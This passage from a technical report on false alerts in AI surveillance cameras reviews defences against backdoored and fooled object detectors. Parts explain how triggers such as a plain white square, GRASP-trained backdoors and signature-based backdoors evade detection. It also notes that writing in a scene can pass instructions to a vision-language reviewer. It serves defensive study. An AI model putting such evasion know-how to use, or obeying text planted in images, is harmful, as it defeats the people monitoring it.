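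At 15 frames a second, a method that wrongly flags even 5% of frames would be useless as a continuous alarm. It makes more sense as a check on detections that are about to cause an alert. It should add a warning for the reviewer rather than cancel the alert, since it would sometimes be wrong about a real intruder. If each blend needs a separate run of the detector, 100 blends would take 6.5 seconds on the Austrian prototype, a delay that would be tolerable in many places.

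*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* criticises Detector Cleanse for assuming full knowledge of the attack. Chan and colleagues say the method needs only a few clean examples and no triggered ones, and the published procedure supports this. However, they tested it only against their own attacks on Faster R-CNN, so it is unclear how well it would work on other backdoors or on the YOLO models common in cameras.

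### Corrupting, restoring and voting

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to destroy the trigger before the image reaches the detector. It relies on triggers and real objects reacting differently to image damage. Blur might make a chessboard trigger fail, while a change in contrast hardly affects it. Most kinds of damage make real objects harder to recognise, but the effect varies less from one kind to another.

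The software makes 45 damaged versions of each picture, using 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at three strengths. An image-generating model then restores each version. It has learned from a large collection of ordinary pictures what objects usually look like, so it tends to repair a person or a car but not an artificial pattern. The detector runs on all 45 restored versions, and the software groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. The distance between two boxes is

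D = (1 − IoU) + d

where d is the distance between their centres as a fraction of the picture's size. Boxes with a distance of 0.5 or less count as neighbours. A group needs about 10 boxes to survive, and the software keeps the one with the highest confidence. A false person that appears in only three or four versions disappears at this stage.

Zeng and colleagues' most striking result is for a backdoor that relabels everything in a picture as a person. With YOLOv5 on COCO, the trigger reduced mAP from 52.8% to 0.4%. ODPure restored it to 52.0% and cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 1.5%. For object generation, which is closer to a false alert in an empty yard, the result depends heavily on the trigger:

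| Success rate of object generation, before → after ODPure | Chessboard | Poké Ball | Plain white square |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 65.1% → 0.0% | 96.8% → 15.4% | 73.7% → 37.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 98.4% → 0.0% | 99.6% → 6.7% | 92.7% → 52.7% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.8% → 0.0% | 99.8% → 29.2% | 88.2% → 57.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 95.4% → 0.0% | 97.6% → 12.0% | 92.6% → 51.2% |

ODPure removed every false person that the chessboard produced, but it failed about half the time against a plain white square. A white square has no fine detail for blur or noise to destroy, and the restoring model may treat it as part of the scene. The vote can't compensate, because a false person needs to appear in only about 10 of the 45 versions, or 22%, to survive. Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure still cuts the attack's success rate by over 60% in this case, but they report reductions of only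 35% to 50% for object generation, and no more than 56% for any attack they tried.

No separate score is given for clean pictures that have passed through ODPure. The closest evidence comes from the object generation tests with the chessboard, since those pictures also contain plenty of real objects. The defence changed mAP by between -0.3 and +4.2 points. The restoration apparently sharpens ordinary pictures enough to help the detector. However, these are everyday photographs, and the results may not apply to a distant person only a few pixels wide.

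### Could ODPure run on a camera?

ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a large desktop graphics card. The Austrian prototype analyses 228 frames in that time. A camera chip has far less computing power and memory, so ODPure can't screen live video on a camera, and even checking an occasional picture there would probably be impractical.

Skipping the restoration would save nearly all the time, since damaging the pictures and voting take less than 0.05 seconds. Running the detector 45 times would add about three seconds on the Austrian prototype. But when Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure without restoration against a backdoor that hides objects, the attack's success rate was still 88.2% on VOC and 94.5% on COCO. They don't report the same test for object generation, so this faster version might work against false alerts, but someone would have to test it.

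A server could use the full method to check pictures attached to alerts. In the earlier example of 9,500 cameras that each raise one false alert a month, one graphics card would take 79 minutes to check each day's 317 alerts. Zeng and colleagues expect faster image-generating models to shorten that time. The server would need the original picture, so the method wouldn't help with cameras that don't keep pictures.

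### Measuring the chip's power and radio emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend partly on the data it is processing. Attackers can use these side channels to steal secrets, but defenders could also use them to notice unusual activity. In the preprint *SentinelAI*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues claim to detect 97.4% of attacks this way, with a 1.6% false positive rate and a delay of 3.1 milliseconds. The attacks they tested include backdoor triggers and physical patches.

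The system first records the normal power use, emissions and processing time for each class the model can report. It then compares these physical measurements for each new picture with that record, and checks the activity inside the neural network. A final stage combines the two kinds of evidence. The system detected 84.6% of attacks without the physical measurements and 78.1% with the physical measurements alone.

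The method makes a separate decision each time the model runs on a frame. At 15 frames a second, a camera processes 1,296,000 frames a day, so a false-warning rate of 1.6% would produce about 20,700 false warnings per camera. The method would be much more useful if it examined only the frames that cause alerts. For a camera that raises one alert a month, it would then give a false warning about once every five years.

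The result may also not carry over to surveillance for other reasons. Sato and colleagues tested image classifiers, which give one answer per picture, so they could record a normal pattern for each answer. A detector may identify three people, a car and a dog in the same frame, and there are a huge number of such combinations. The method also needs an electromagnetic probe on each device, which would be expensive to add to thousands of cameras.

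The measurements seem coarse for the purpose. On one phone chip, the model took 12.4 milliseconds per picture. The system reads power 1,000 times a second and emissions 10,000 times a second, so it gets about 12 power readings and 124 emission readings per picture. Sato and colleagues argue that attacks make the network follow unusual branches, but an ordinary image classifier performs the same operations in the same order for every picture. The data can still change the power use slightly, so the idea isn't impossible, but such clear results from so few readings are surprising.

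The preprint also appears unfinished, as its acknowledgements still have a placeholder for the funders' names. The detection rates average about 97.1% across the six attacks, and almost the same across the eight devices and the four data sets, but Sato and colleagues claim 97.4%. Unequal numbers of tests could explain the difference, but the preprint doesn't include those numbers. Until another team repeats the experiment on a real detector, the preprint is weak evidence that side channels could protect a camera.

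### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker can usually study a published defence before planting a backdoor, and can keep changing the backdoor until the defence misses it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The white square in the ODPure tests is a simple example. Zeng and colleagues chose it, without any complicated calculation, because they expected it to withstand blur and noise. It raised the success rate of object generation after the defence from zero to as much as 57%.

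Scanners have the same problem. One of the TrojAI teams developed GRASP, a way of training an image classifier so that small adjustments to a pattern no longer lead a scanner towards the trigger. Backdoors trained this way still worked and got past scanners that rely on those adjustments. Reese and colleagues also note that trigger inversion works poorly when there are several triggers for the same class, or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. A search for a small patch misses a colour filter over the whole picture, which some TrojAI classifiers had as a trigger. Detector Cleanse relies on the trigger producing unusually high confidence, so an attacker might get past it by training the model to identify the false person with lower confidence.

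Sato and colleagues report that their system's detection rate fell only from 97.4% to 93.5% over ten rounds of adaptation, while the rate without physical measurements fell by 37.8 percentage points. They attribute the difference to the attacker having to make the network's activity and the chip's emissions look normal at the same time. The principle is sensible, though their figures need confirmation.

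Adapting an attack to evade one defence can also weaken it in other ways. A plain white square resembles a sheet of paper, a sign or a distant headlight, so a backdoor that responds to one is more likely to cause accidental false alerts and be noticed by the owner. A false detection of a person with a lower confidence score is easier to remove by raising the threshold. An attacker who must pass several different checks therefore has fewer good options, which is one reason Reese and colleagues recommend combining them. None of these studies tested the same backdoor against both a scanner before installation and input screening during use.

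### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if the computing time it needs doesn't grow unmanageably as the problem gets larger. If a test A gives the answer 1 when it judges that a model has a backdoor, then "undetectable" means that

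|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]| ≈ 0

The test is just as likely to accuse a clean model as a backdoored one, so it does no better than guessing.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, the same technique that protects a camera's updates. If an input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key, the altered model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Someone who can only feed pictures to the model would have to forge a signature to find even one picture on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, which cryptographers generally accept.

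This proof doesn't cover someone who can inspect the network and might notice the part that checks signatures. A second construction is undetectable even to someone with the complete network and its training data. But it applies only to certain simple networks that keep many of their randomly chosen weights, and it depends on the assumption that other mathematical problems are hard. Ordinary detectors are much more complicated, and training adjusts their weights throughout the network.

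The backdoors in BadDet do not match either construction, and ODSCAN's results show that a scanner can find many backdoors in practice. But the proofs rule out an efficient scanner that could certify every possible model as clean. An owner with only a compiled file is in a position fairly close to the one in the first proof, because they can test the model on pictures but cannot easily examine the network.

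A signature, like an invisible trigger, would be difficult to use against a camera from outside, because sensor noise and image processing would probably change the bits it depends on. Damaging and restoring each picture, as ODPure does, would probably break the signature too, even if the owner never found out that the model had a backdoor.

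## Checking an alert against other evidence

An owner who can't rule out a backdoor can still check whether a particular detection is plausible. A real person stays in view for more than an instant, moves at a believable speed, appears on any other camera that covers the same spot, and gives off heat. These checks don't require access to the model's weights, so they work even if the detector is a compiled file from a vendor. They are weakest when the same thing, such as a shared flaw or a realistic poster of a person, causes both the detector and the check to fail.

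### Persistence and plausible motion

In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026), a persistence rule reduced a fire detector's false alarms from 13 to 1 on 25 clips without a fire. The system still caught 23 of 24 real fires. With so few clips, the true false-alarm rate could be well above the observed 4%.

Filtering still pictures by confidence, size and colour worked much less well. It cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but it also cut the share of fires detected from 89.7% to 53.6%.

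Dumitru and Spînu also combined number plate readings from successive frames, which raised the number of correct readings from 22 to 27 out of 33. The software misread the remaining plates in almost every frame. A poster or a backdoor trigger can cause the same repeated error, so it helps to check how an object moves as well as how long it stays in view.

Man, Muller and colleagues built such a check for self-driving cars, called PercepGuard, and describe it in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023). It uses only the detector's output. The box around an object in frame i has a centre, a height and a width, written b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i). A small neural network R takes the boxes in order and updates a running summary g:

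g_i = R(b_i, g_(i−1))

The network uses this summary to predict which class of object would move and change shape in that way. If the detector reports a person but the boxes behave like a car's, PercepGuard issues a warning. It needs about five frames, or one second of the driving video used in the tests. It wrongly rejected 5% of real objects in that video and 8% in a driving simulator. When the researchers trained it in the simulator and tested it on real video, it rejected 17%, so an owner would probably have to train it on views from their own cameras.

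The attacks in the main tests tried to make a car look like a person to the detector. The results depended on what the attacker knew and controlled:

| Attacker | Extra information for PercepGuard | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a patch, unaware of PercepGuard | None | 99.6–100% |
| Adds a patch designed to evade PercepGuard | None | 86–99% |
| Projects such a pattern over more than half the picture | None | 42% |
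| Projects such a pattern over a large area, in simulation | Speeds of the vehicle and the object | 97% |
| Adds a patch and falsifies both speeds, in simulation | Speeds of the vehicle and the object | 73% |

PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks in real driving tests, in which a television on the back of a truck or a projector in the car behind displayed the attack images. The two attacks it missed used pictures of people, shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a believable walking speed. Someone who carried a life-size photograph past a surveillance camera at that pace might also evade the check.

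Man and colleagues studied objects that the detector misclassifies, and claim only that PercepGuard can "potentially" detect invented ones. A false person who stands still in an empty yard may behave no differently from a real one. The researchers also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the check, so PercepGuard offers no protection against an intruder who controls the camera. Implausible speeds are easier to recognise from a fixed camera than from a car, whose own movement affects how objects appear to move.

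*VOGUES* (2024) describes a system that tests whether an object's parts behave consistently over time. It detected 96.78% of attacks and wrongly rejected 3.29% of genuine objects. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes a defense against "ghosts", patterns that a projector creates in the camera's picture. The defense looks for a ghost that overlaps a detected object. In the worst case, its false positive and false negative rates were both 5%.

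### Other cameras and other sensors

If two cameras cover the same ground, software can check whether their detections match in position. It uses the point where a person's feet meet the ground in one picture to locate them on the site, then calculates where they should appear in the other picture. A second view can also help expose a flat image that one camera has detected as a person. A flat figure half a metre wide, facing the first camera, looks only 25 centimetres wide to a camera 60 degrees to the side. An anamorphic picture, which is distorted to look solid from one viewpoint, would look solid to only one of the two cameras. If an intruder has taken control of only one camera, the other can still be used to check its alerts.

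Two cameras seldom cover exactly the same area, so software that rejects one camera's alert because the other detects no one will also reject alerts about real intruders in the second camera's blind spot. If both cameras run the same backdoored model and have the trigger in view, they will probably both report a person.

Checking an alert with a different type of sensor avoids some of these problems. A poster has no body heat for a thermal sensor to detect, and a projected figure doesn't reflect radar as a person does. *Clustered Edge Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for fires, in which a camera that detects flames requests air quality, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity readings from nearby devices before it raises an alert. This is still a concept, and its error rates haven't been measured. It would suit a camera in a warehouse better than one on a hillside, which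 may detect smoke several kilometres away, long before the air around it changes. Fewer sensors can help check a weapon alert, because thermal sensors and radar can confirm that somebody is there but not that the object in their hand is a gun.

### When two checks make the same mistake

Suppose that a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes and a second model does so in 5%. If the system sends an alert only when both agree, it seems natural to multiply the rates and expect false alerts in 0.05% of scenes. The correct formula is

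P(both err) = P(detector errs) × P(second model errs, given that the detector erred)

The combined error rate is 0.05% only if the second model still errs 5% of the time in the scenes that fooled the detector. If it errs in 60% of those scenes, the combined rate is 0.6%, or 12 times as high.

The correlation ρ between the errors gives another way to calculate the combined rate. With a and b as the two false-alarm rates,

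P(both err) = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

| Correlation between errors | Scenes where both err | Per 10,000 empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 0.05% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 27 |
| 0.2 | 0.48% | 48 |
| 0.44 (the maximum for these rates) | 1% | 100 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two models' errors makes false alerts more than five times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At the maximum correlation, the second model errs whenever the detector does, so it removes no false alerts.

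Errors are likely to be somewhat correlated between models, because models tend to fail on the same scenes. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports that two small YOLO models both produced false alarms on video from fixed hillside cameras, where they marked small spots near the horizon. Other false alarms came from fog, clouds and a warm wall lamp. This suggests that a second model of the same family provides weak independent evidence, although it doesn't show how often both models failed on the same picture.

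If two models share training data, their errors can be almost completely correlated. In Chan and colleagues' backdoor tests, the trigger fooled YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN about 98% of the time each. If both models were tested on the same triggers, at least 96% of them would fool both, despite the models' very different designs. Adversarial patches transfer between models less reliably, as the uneven results of the TPatch road tests showed. A second model is therefore most useful if it has a different design, training data from another source, and a supplier who didn't start from the same pretrained model.

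Requiring two models to agree before raising an alert can fail if a shared update introduces the same mistake into both models' settings. If unrelated errors produce a combined false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a common fault that makes both models err in one scene out of 1,000 raises it to about 0.15%. Both models also usually analyse the same video. If someone has replayed old footage, or a backdoor in the image processor has added a person, both models will give the wrong answer even if they analyse the video perfectly.

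Requiring two models to agree also misses real events. If one model detects 95% of intruders, the other detects 90%, and their misses are unrelated, both detect only 85.5% of intruders. A majority vote among three models would miss fewer. If each detects 90% of intruders and has a 5% false-alarm rate, the vote detects 97.2% with a false-alarm rate of 0.73%, again assuming unrelated errors. But if two of the three were trained on the same poisoned pictures, they would form a majority. Running three models of similar size would also cut the Austrian prototype's speed from 15 frames a second to about five.

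### Review by a vision-language model

In a newer practice, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, reviews each alert. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Workflow* presents this as a way to reduce false positives. According to NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Microservice*, the software looks up the video from the time of the alert, and the model downloads it and answers questions set by the operator. The language model in the Austrian prototype, by contrast, has no picture to check, so it can only reword a false detection.

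The available tests suggest that these models clear most harmless scenes but miss many real events. In *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, Yagersew (2026) gave a general-purpose model five frames from each of 169 staged shop videos. The model flagged 6 of the 83 normal clips and missed 35 of the 86 thefts. Yagersew attributes the misses to the evenly spaced frames, which often skipped the moment when the person hid the item. Yagersew plausibly expects better results in live use, where suspicious movements would trigger the review, but this has not been tested.

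Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on single frames from wildfire cameras. The models detected only 51% to 64% of the frames that contained smoke. Adding an earlier, smoke-free frame from the same camera, which a fixed camera can easily store, raised this to between 55% and 74%, but the time between the two frames revealed whether the later one contained smoke. Without that clue, the earlier frame raised the detection rate by only about 6 percentage points.

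Both studies tested models on ordinary scenes and real events, not on a detector's own false alerts. False alerts are probably harder to dismiss, because one model has already mistaken them for real events. An owner would want to know how many of an edge detector's false alerts the review removes and how many correct alerts it drops, but no study here measured exactly that.

Using Yagersew's rates in place of the missing figures gives a rough idea of the consequences. In the earlier example of 9,500 cameras, reviewers faced 114,000 false alerts a year and nine real guns. A model with those rates would reduce the false alerts to about 8,200 but would, on average, pass only about five of the nine guns. Detecting shoplifting and detecting guns are very different tasks, so this estimate shows only why clearing most false alerts isn't enough. It would be safer to use the model's answer to rank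 alerts for a person to review than to let it cancel them.

A model that checks alerts also needs to be able to reject them. *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (Puech, Thuau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on each device chooses videos to send to a larger model on a server. The researchers told the larger model that the footage showed a crime and asked it to pick one of four types, so it could not reject a false alert. Of the 150 normal videos, 50 reached it, and all 50 were labelled as incidents. When the researchers gave the same model all the videos and allowed it to answer "normal", it recognised 95.3% of the normal ones.

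Models that describe alerts can introduce new errors. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes a woman in Houston whose Wyze camera mistook a car's brake lights for a fire and reported that her neighbour's house was burning. Other owners received alerts that described a raccoon as a bear and a reflection in a window as an intruder. Wyze says the descriptions are usually accurate and improving, and Ring says they may occasionally be imprecise. The article's examples are anecdotes and don't establish an error rate. In the Houston case, something had changed in front of the camera, and the false alarm came from the description. A plain motion alert would have been less informative but less frightening.

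### Misleading writing in the scene

A vision-language model may treat words on a sign, a shirt or a phone screen as facts about the scene, or even as instructions, because it receives the picture and the operator's question together. A false label could make the model report a harmless object as dangerous, and a reassuring notice could make it dismiss a real threat. An attacker can do this without access to the model or a pattern computed to fool it. Innocent writing, such as the text on a film poster, might have the same effect.

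The software could cover any text it finds and repeat the review, then send the alert to a person if the two answers differ. The second review doubles the work and hides useful details, such as the name on a delivery van. Telling the model to ignore writing may help, but only if the model follows that instruction instead of one written in the scene. The owner can limit the damage by preventing the model from unlocking doors, calling the police or deleting an alert on its own.

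### Monitoring the whole fleet

Some tampering shows up only across many alerts. In the earlier car-park example, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised a camera's alerts from 6 a night to 12. If alerts occur independently, an untampered camera that averages 6 a night will produce 12 or more on about 2% of nights. Across 1,000 untampered cameras, a warning set at 12 alerts would go off falsely about 20 times a night.

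Weekly totals are far more informative. The normal total is 42, with a standard deviation of √42, or about 6.5. The altered camera would produce 84, more than six standard deviations above normal. Real alerts come in bursts, so the owner should allow a wider margin, but a doubling that lasts all week would still be noticeable.

Comparing a camera's alert count with its neighbours' helps to distinguish tampering from a storm, which affects all of them. It doesn't help with a bad update that changes every camera at once, but the owner can detect one by installing the update on a few cameras first and comparing their counts with the rest. Keeping an old baseline as well as a recent one helps to detect an attacker who raises the count slowly, so that each week looks much like the last. Counts will not reveal a single forged message or a backdoor that someone triggers once.

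The owner can also test a camera with a known scene. A guard walks a marked route at an unpredictable time and then leaves it empty, and the owner checks that the alert began and ended when it should. Unlike a test picture sent over the network, this tests the lens, image processor, settings and message delivery together. It won't activate an unknown trigger, and spending two minutes at each of 1,000 cameras takes about 33 hours.

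Limits on automatic escalation reduce the harm from false alerts that pass the other checks. In the example of 9,500 cameras, false alerts average about 0.22 a minute, so five or more should occur in the same minute by chance only about twice a year. The owner could set the system to stop locking doors or calling the police automatically when that happens, and to ask a person to decide. The limit must also stop escalation once an alert is cancelled, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

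Limits that hide alerts, rather than only delaying automatic action, give attackers an opening. Dumitru and Spînu's system suppresses repeated alarms for the same camera, type of event and subject, so that a guard doesn't receive hundreds about one person. It still raises separate alarms for a knife and a pistol. A simpler rule that muted all alerts from the camera would let someone set off a harmless alert and then walk in without triggering another.

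### Delay, missed events and video leaving the camera

A check over five frames takes a third of a second on the Austrian prototype, which hardly matters to a guard. Review by a vision-language model takes longer. In Yagersew's tests, it averaged 64 seconds a clip through a shared online service, and he expects 0.5 to 3 seconds on a dedicated graphics card. His system allows at most ten reviews a minute, so 1,000 simultaneous alerts would need 100 minutes. Its waiting list holds only 100 alerts. The system retries each one at most twice within 30 seconds and sends none without a verdict. Many false detections at once could therefore prevent a real one from reaching a person.

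Using several checks in a row also rejects more real events. Dumitru and Spînu's persistence rule kept 96% of real fires, PercepGuard accepted 95% of real objects, and Yagersew's model recognised 59% of thefts. If one system combined three checks with those rates and their errors were independent, only 54% of real events would pass all three. A check that adds a warning to an alert instead of blocking it avoids this loss, but gives the guard more to read.

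Sending clips for review loses some of the privacy that edge analysis provides. In Puech and colleagues' tests, 51.4% of the videos left the device, and the system still missed 29.3% of the incidents. A more sensitive setting cut the misses to 22.9% but sent 57.9% of the videos. The researchers note that ordinary footage contains far fewer incidents than their test collection. But their small model also forwarded a third of the normal videos, so a camera that recorded nothing unusual might still send a third of its footage.

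If a detector rarely raises alerts, uploading a short clip with each one preserves nearly all of the bandwidth saving. At 5.6 megabits per second, a ten-second clip is 7 megabytes. The 317 daily alerts in the 9,500-camera example would total about 2.2 gigabytes a day, compared with roughly 575 terabytes for continuous video. But these clips are the footage most likely to show people, and somebody who can cause false alerts can also make the cameras upload more of it.

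Checks on motion avoid this because they need bounding boxes rather than pictures. PercepGuard's basic network has only about 11,000 weights, compared with millions in a typical detector, so it could probably run on the camera. The Austrian prototype would have to keep each box's coordinates for a few frames instead of one, but it could still discard every picture immediately.

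## Measuring and limiting the false-alert rate

Checking alerts against motion, other sensors and a second model reduces false alerts, but the owner still needs to know how many remain. The owner can judge a vendor's claimed false-alert rate, such as 0.01%, only by knowing what it is a percentage of, what scenes and threshold the vendor used, and how much footage the test covered.

### What a false-alert rate has to specify

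Whether errors are counted by frame or by alert can change which of two cameras looks worse. Suppose that for two hours camera A mistakes a coat under a lamp for a person, while camera B mistakes passing shadows for a person in 20 single frames spread over the day. At 15.2 frames a second, A errs in 109,440 frames, or 8.3% of the day's total, and B in 0.0015%, so A's error rate per frame is over 5,000 times B's. If both cameras send an alert each time a person seems to appear, however, A sends one false alert and B sends 20.

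The most useful unit for planning is false alerts per camera-day (one camera running for one day), counted after any persistence rule is applied but before anyone reviews the alerts. Estimating the number of alerts from a rate per event, such as the share of passing cats that cause an alert, also requires knowing how many cats pass.

A false-alert rate measured in a lit corridor is a poor predictor of the rate in a car park in the rain. It also applies to only one confidence threshold. The vendor should report the share of real events detected at the same threshold, because a camera that never raises an alert has a false-alert rate of zero but detects nothing.

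The usual accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), is no substitute for measuring the false-alert rate. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021), a study of how to check objects for missing parts, showed that three popular detectors can report a missing part where it would normally be. It also points out that mAP hardly registers such errors if their confidence is low. Average precision ranks detections from the most to the least confident, so if a detector finds all 100 real objects with scores above 0.6 and reports 1,000 nonexistent ones with scores below 0.5, its average precision is still 100%. A camera with a threshold of 0.25, like the Austrian prototype, could act on many of those false detections.

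### The rule of three

A test with no false alerts doesn't show that the rate is zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If false alerts occur independently at an average rate of λ per camera-day, the chance of seeing none in n camera-days is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a lucky result would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

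By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 camera-days without a false alert allow a rate of up to 0.003 per camera-day, with 95% confidence. Across the 9,500 cameras in the earlier example, a rate of 0.003 would mean about 28 false alerts a day. The lawyer for the Kenwood students alleges 12 false positives a day in Baltimore County. A system with the alleged rate would have a 28% chance of producing no false alerts in 1,000 camera-days.

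For a fleet of 9,500 cameras to produce at most one false alert a day, the rate must be no higher than 1/9,500 per camera-day. Showing this requires 3 × 9,500 = 28,500 camera-days without a false alert. Ten test cameras would need nearly eight years to collect that much data, while the whole fleet would need three days.

If the test does produce false alerts, the upper limit rises:

| False alerts in 1,000 camera-days | Best estimate for 9,500 cameras, per day | 95% upper limit, per day |
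|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 45 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 95 | 161 |

When a test produces no false alerts, only more test data, not a better model, can lower the resulting limit on the false-alert rate. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) derives a comparable bound for a different kind of detector, one implanted inside a neural network. That bound also depends only on the number of samples when the test data produce no false positives.

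Dumitru and Spînu's persistence rule produced one false alarm in 25 clips, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 18% per clip.

These calculations treat every camera-day as an independent sample, which is optimistic. Three days of footage from the whole fleet include no change of season, and a hundred days from ten cameras include only ten views. A good test needs many cameras and many months, even if a smaller or shorter one would supply enough camera-days.

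### Conformal methods

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate at a fixed threshold, while conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target.

Suppose that an owner collects 999 camera-nights when nobody was there, and records the highest score that the detector gave to a false person on each. The owner sorts these scores, sets the threshold at the tenth highest, and has the camera raise an alert only for higher scores. If the next empty night resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alert that night is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, with n calibration nights and the threshold at the kth highest score,

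P(false alert on the next night) ≤ k ÷ (n + 1)

This guarantee holds for any detector and any distribution of scores. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) note that such guarantees are valid for a data set of any size. They extend the approach to object detection, which involves two tasks in sequence, each with its own setting.

A small data set still limits how low the target can be. With 999 nights, the lowest error rate the owner can guarantee is one in 1,000. To guarantee an average of one false alert a night across 9,500 cameras, the owner would need at least 9,499 empty nights. That is a third of the 28,500 required by the rule of three, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of nights the owner might have collected, so the threshold from one unlucky set could perform worse.

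The guarantee also doesn't limit how many intruders the camera misses. If false detections of people scored above 0.95 on ten of the empty nights, the threshold would have to be at least that high, and the camera might then ignore most real people.

### Why an attacker can break both guarantees

Both methods assume that the future resembles the test. Let r be the false-alert rate on ordinary camera-days, q the share of camera-days on which someone attacks, and s the average number of false alerts on an attacked camera-day. The overall rate is then

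(1 − q) × r + q × s

Testing on ordinary footage measures r but not s, and the attacker decides q. Suppose a backdoored detector passes the full test of 28,500 camera-days, and someone then shows the trigger to 100 cameras a day. At a success rate of 98%, as in Chan and colleagues' digital tests, this would cause 98 false alerts a day, even though the test had correctly shown that the system would average no more than one on an ordinary day.

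The ranking argument behind conformal methods also fails under attack, because it requires the next score to be a random draw from the same pool as the calibration scores. An attacker computing an adversarial patch keeps adjusting it until the score is high enough. The tester could include attacks in the calibration data, but the guarantee would then cover only a similar mixture of attacks, and the attacker could try something else.

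A change to the model also invalidates the results, even if it isn't malicious. If the vendor releases a new version every seven weeks, testing each one for 28,500 camera-days would occupy about 580 cameras continuously. Replaying recorded footage would be quicker. At the 55 streams per graphics card that Omnilert claims, 20 cards would finish in under four weeks, although the recordings would fill about 1.7 petabytes at 5.6 megabits per second. If the developers used the same footage for every version, they would gradually tune the model to it, so they would need to replace some of the footage. The test should use the compiled file that the cameras run, so that attestation can show which cameras have loaded the version that passed.

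### Proofs against very small changes

Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's output in a particular way. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, so it doesn't depend on future inputs resembling past ones.

The most widely used method is randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. A small change to the picture only slightly changes the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. For a classifier, *Position* (2025) gives the size of change that the vote can withstand as

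radius = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is 0.32.

Detectors are harder to certify because they produce a varying number of boxes with numerical coordinates. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, presented what they believe was the first certified defence for them. They take the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies, since a few wild values would distort an average. They prove that for any change smaller than ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy results:

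lower percentile = Φ(−ε ÷ σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε ÷ σ)

The tests used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which give the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for the left edge of a box are at pixels 100 and 110, no change within the permitted size can move the median edge outside that range.

The method also covers false detections created by an attack, which matter most for false alerts. To calculate a guaranteed precision, Chiang and colleagues count the largest number of boxes that any permitted change could produce. For an empty yard, their proof implies that no permitted change can create a false detection of a person if the detector finds one in fewer than 7.5% of the noisy copies. With the 2,000 copies they used, allowing for sampling error lowers this limit to roughly 5%.

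The permitted changes are tiny. The limit of 0.36 applies to the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes are spread evenly over a colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels, each pixel value can change by less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255. Chan and colleagues' 9 by 9 pixel chessboard trigger has a norm of about 4.5, or 12 times the limit, at their usual strength on a bright background. A printed patch usually covers more pixels and changes them more strongly.

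The guaranteed performance is also poor. Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's average precision on COCO from 48.7% to about 32%, and the guaranteed minimum under attack was only about 4%. When Chiang and colleagues actually attacked the detector, recall (the share of real objects found) fell by only 1.1%, so it is probably much more robust than they could prove. But on the Austrian prototype, 2,000 runs would take 130 seconds per picture, long enough for an intruder to leave.

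Newer work reduces the computing time, though so far only for classifiers. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the repeated sampling with a direct calculation on the model's output probabilities. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on two small boards, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. A speed-up that large would cut the 130 seconds to about a quarter of a second, but nobody has shown that the method works for detectors, and it wouldn't enlarge the permitted change enough to cover a printed patch.

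### Proofs against patches

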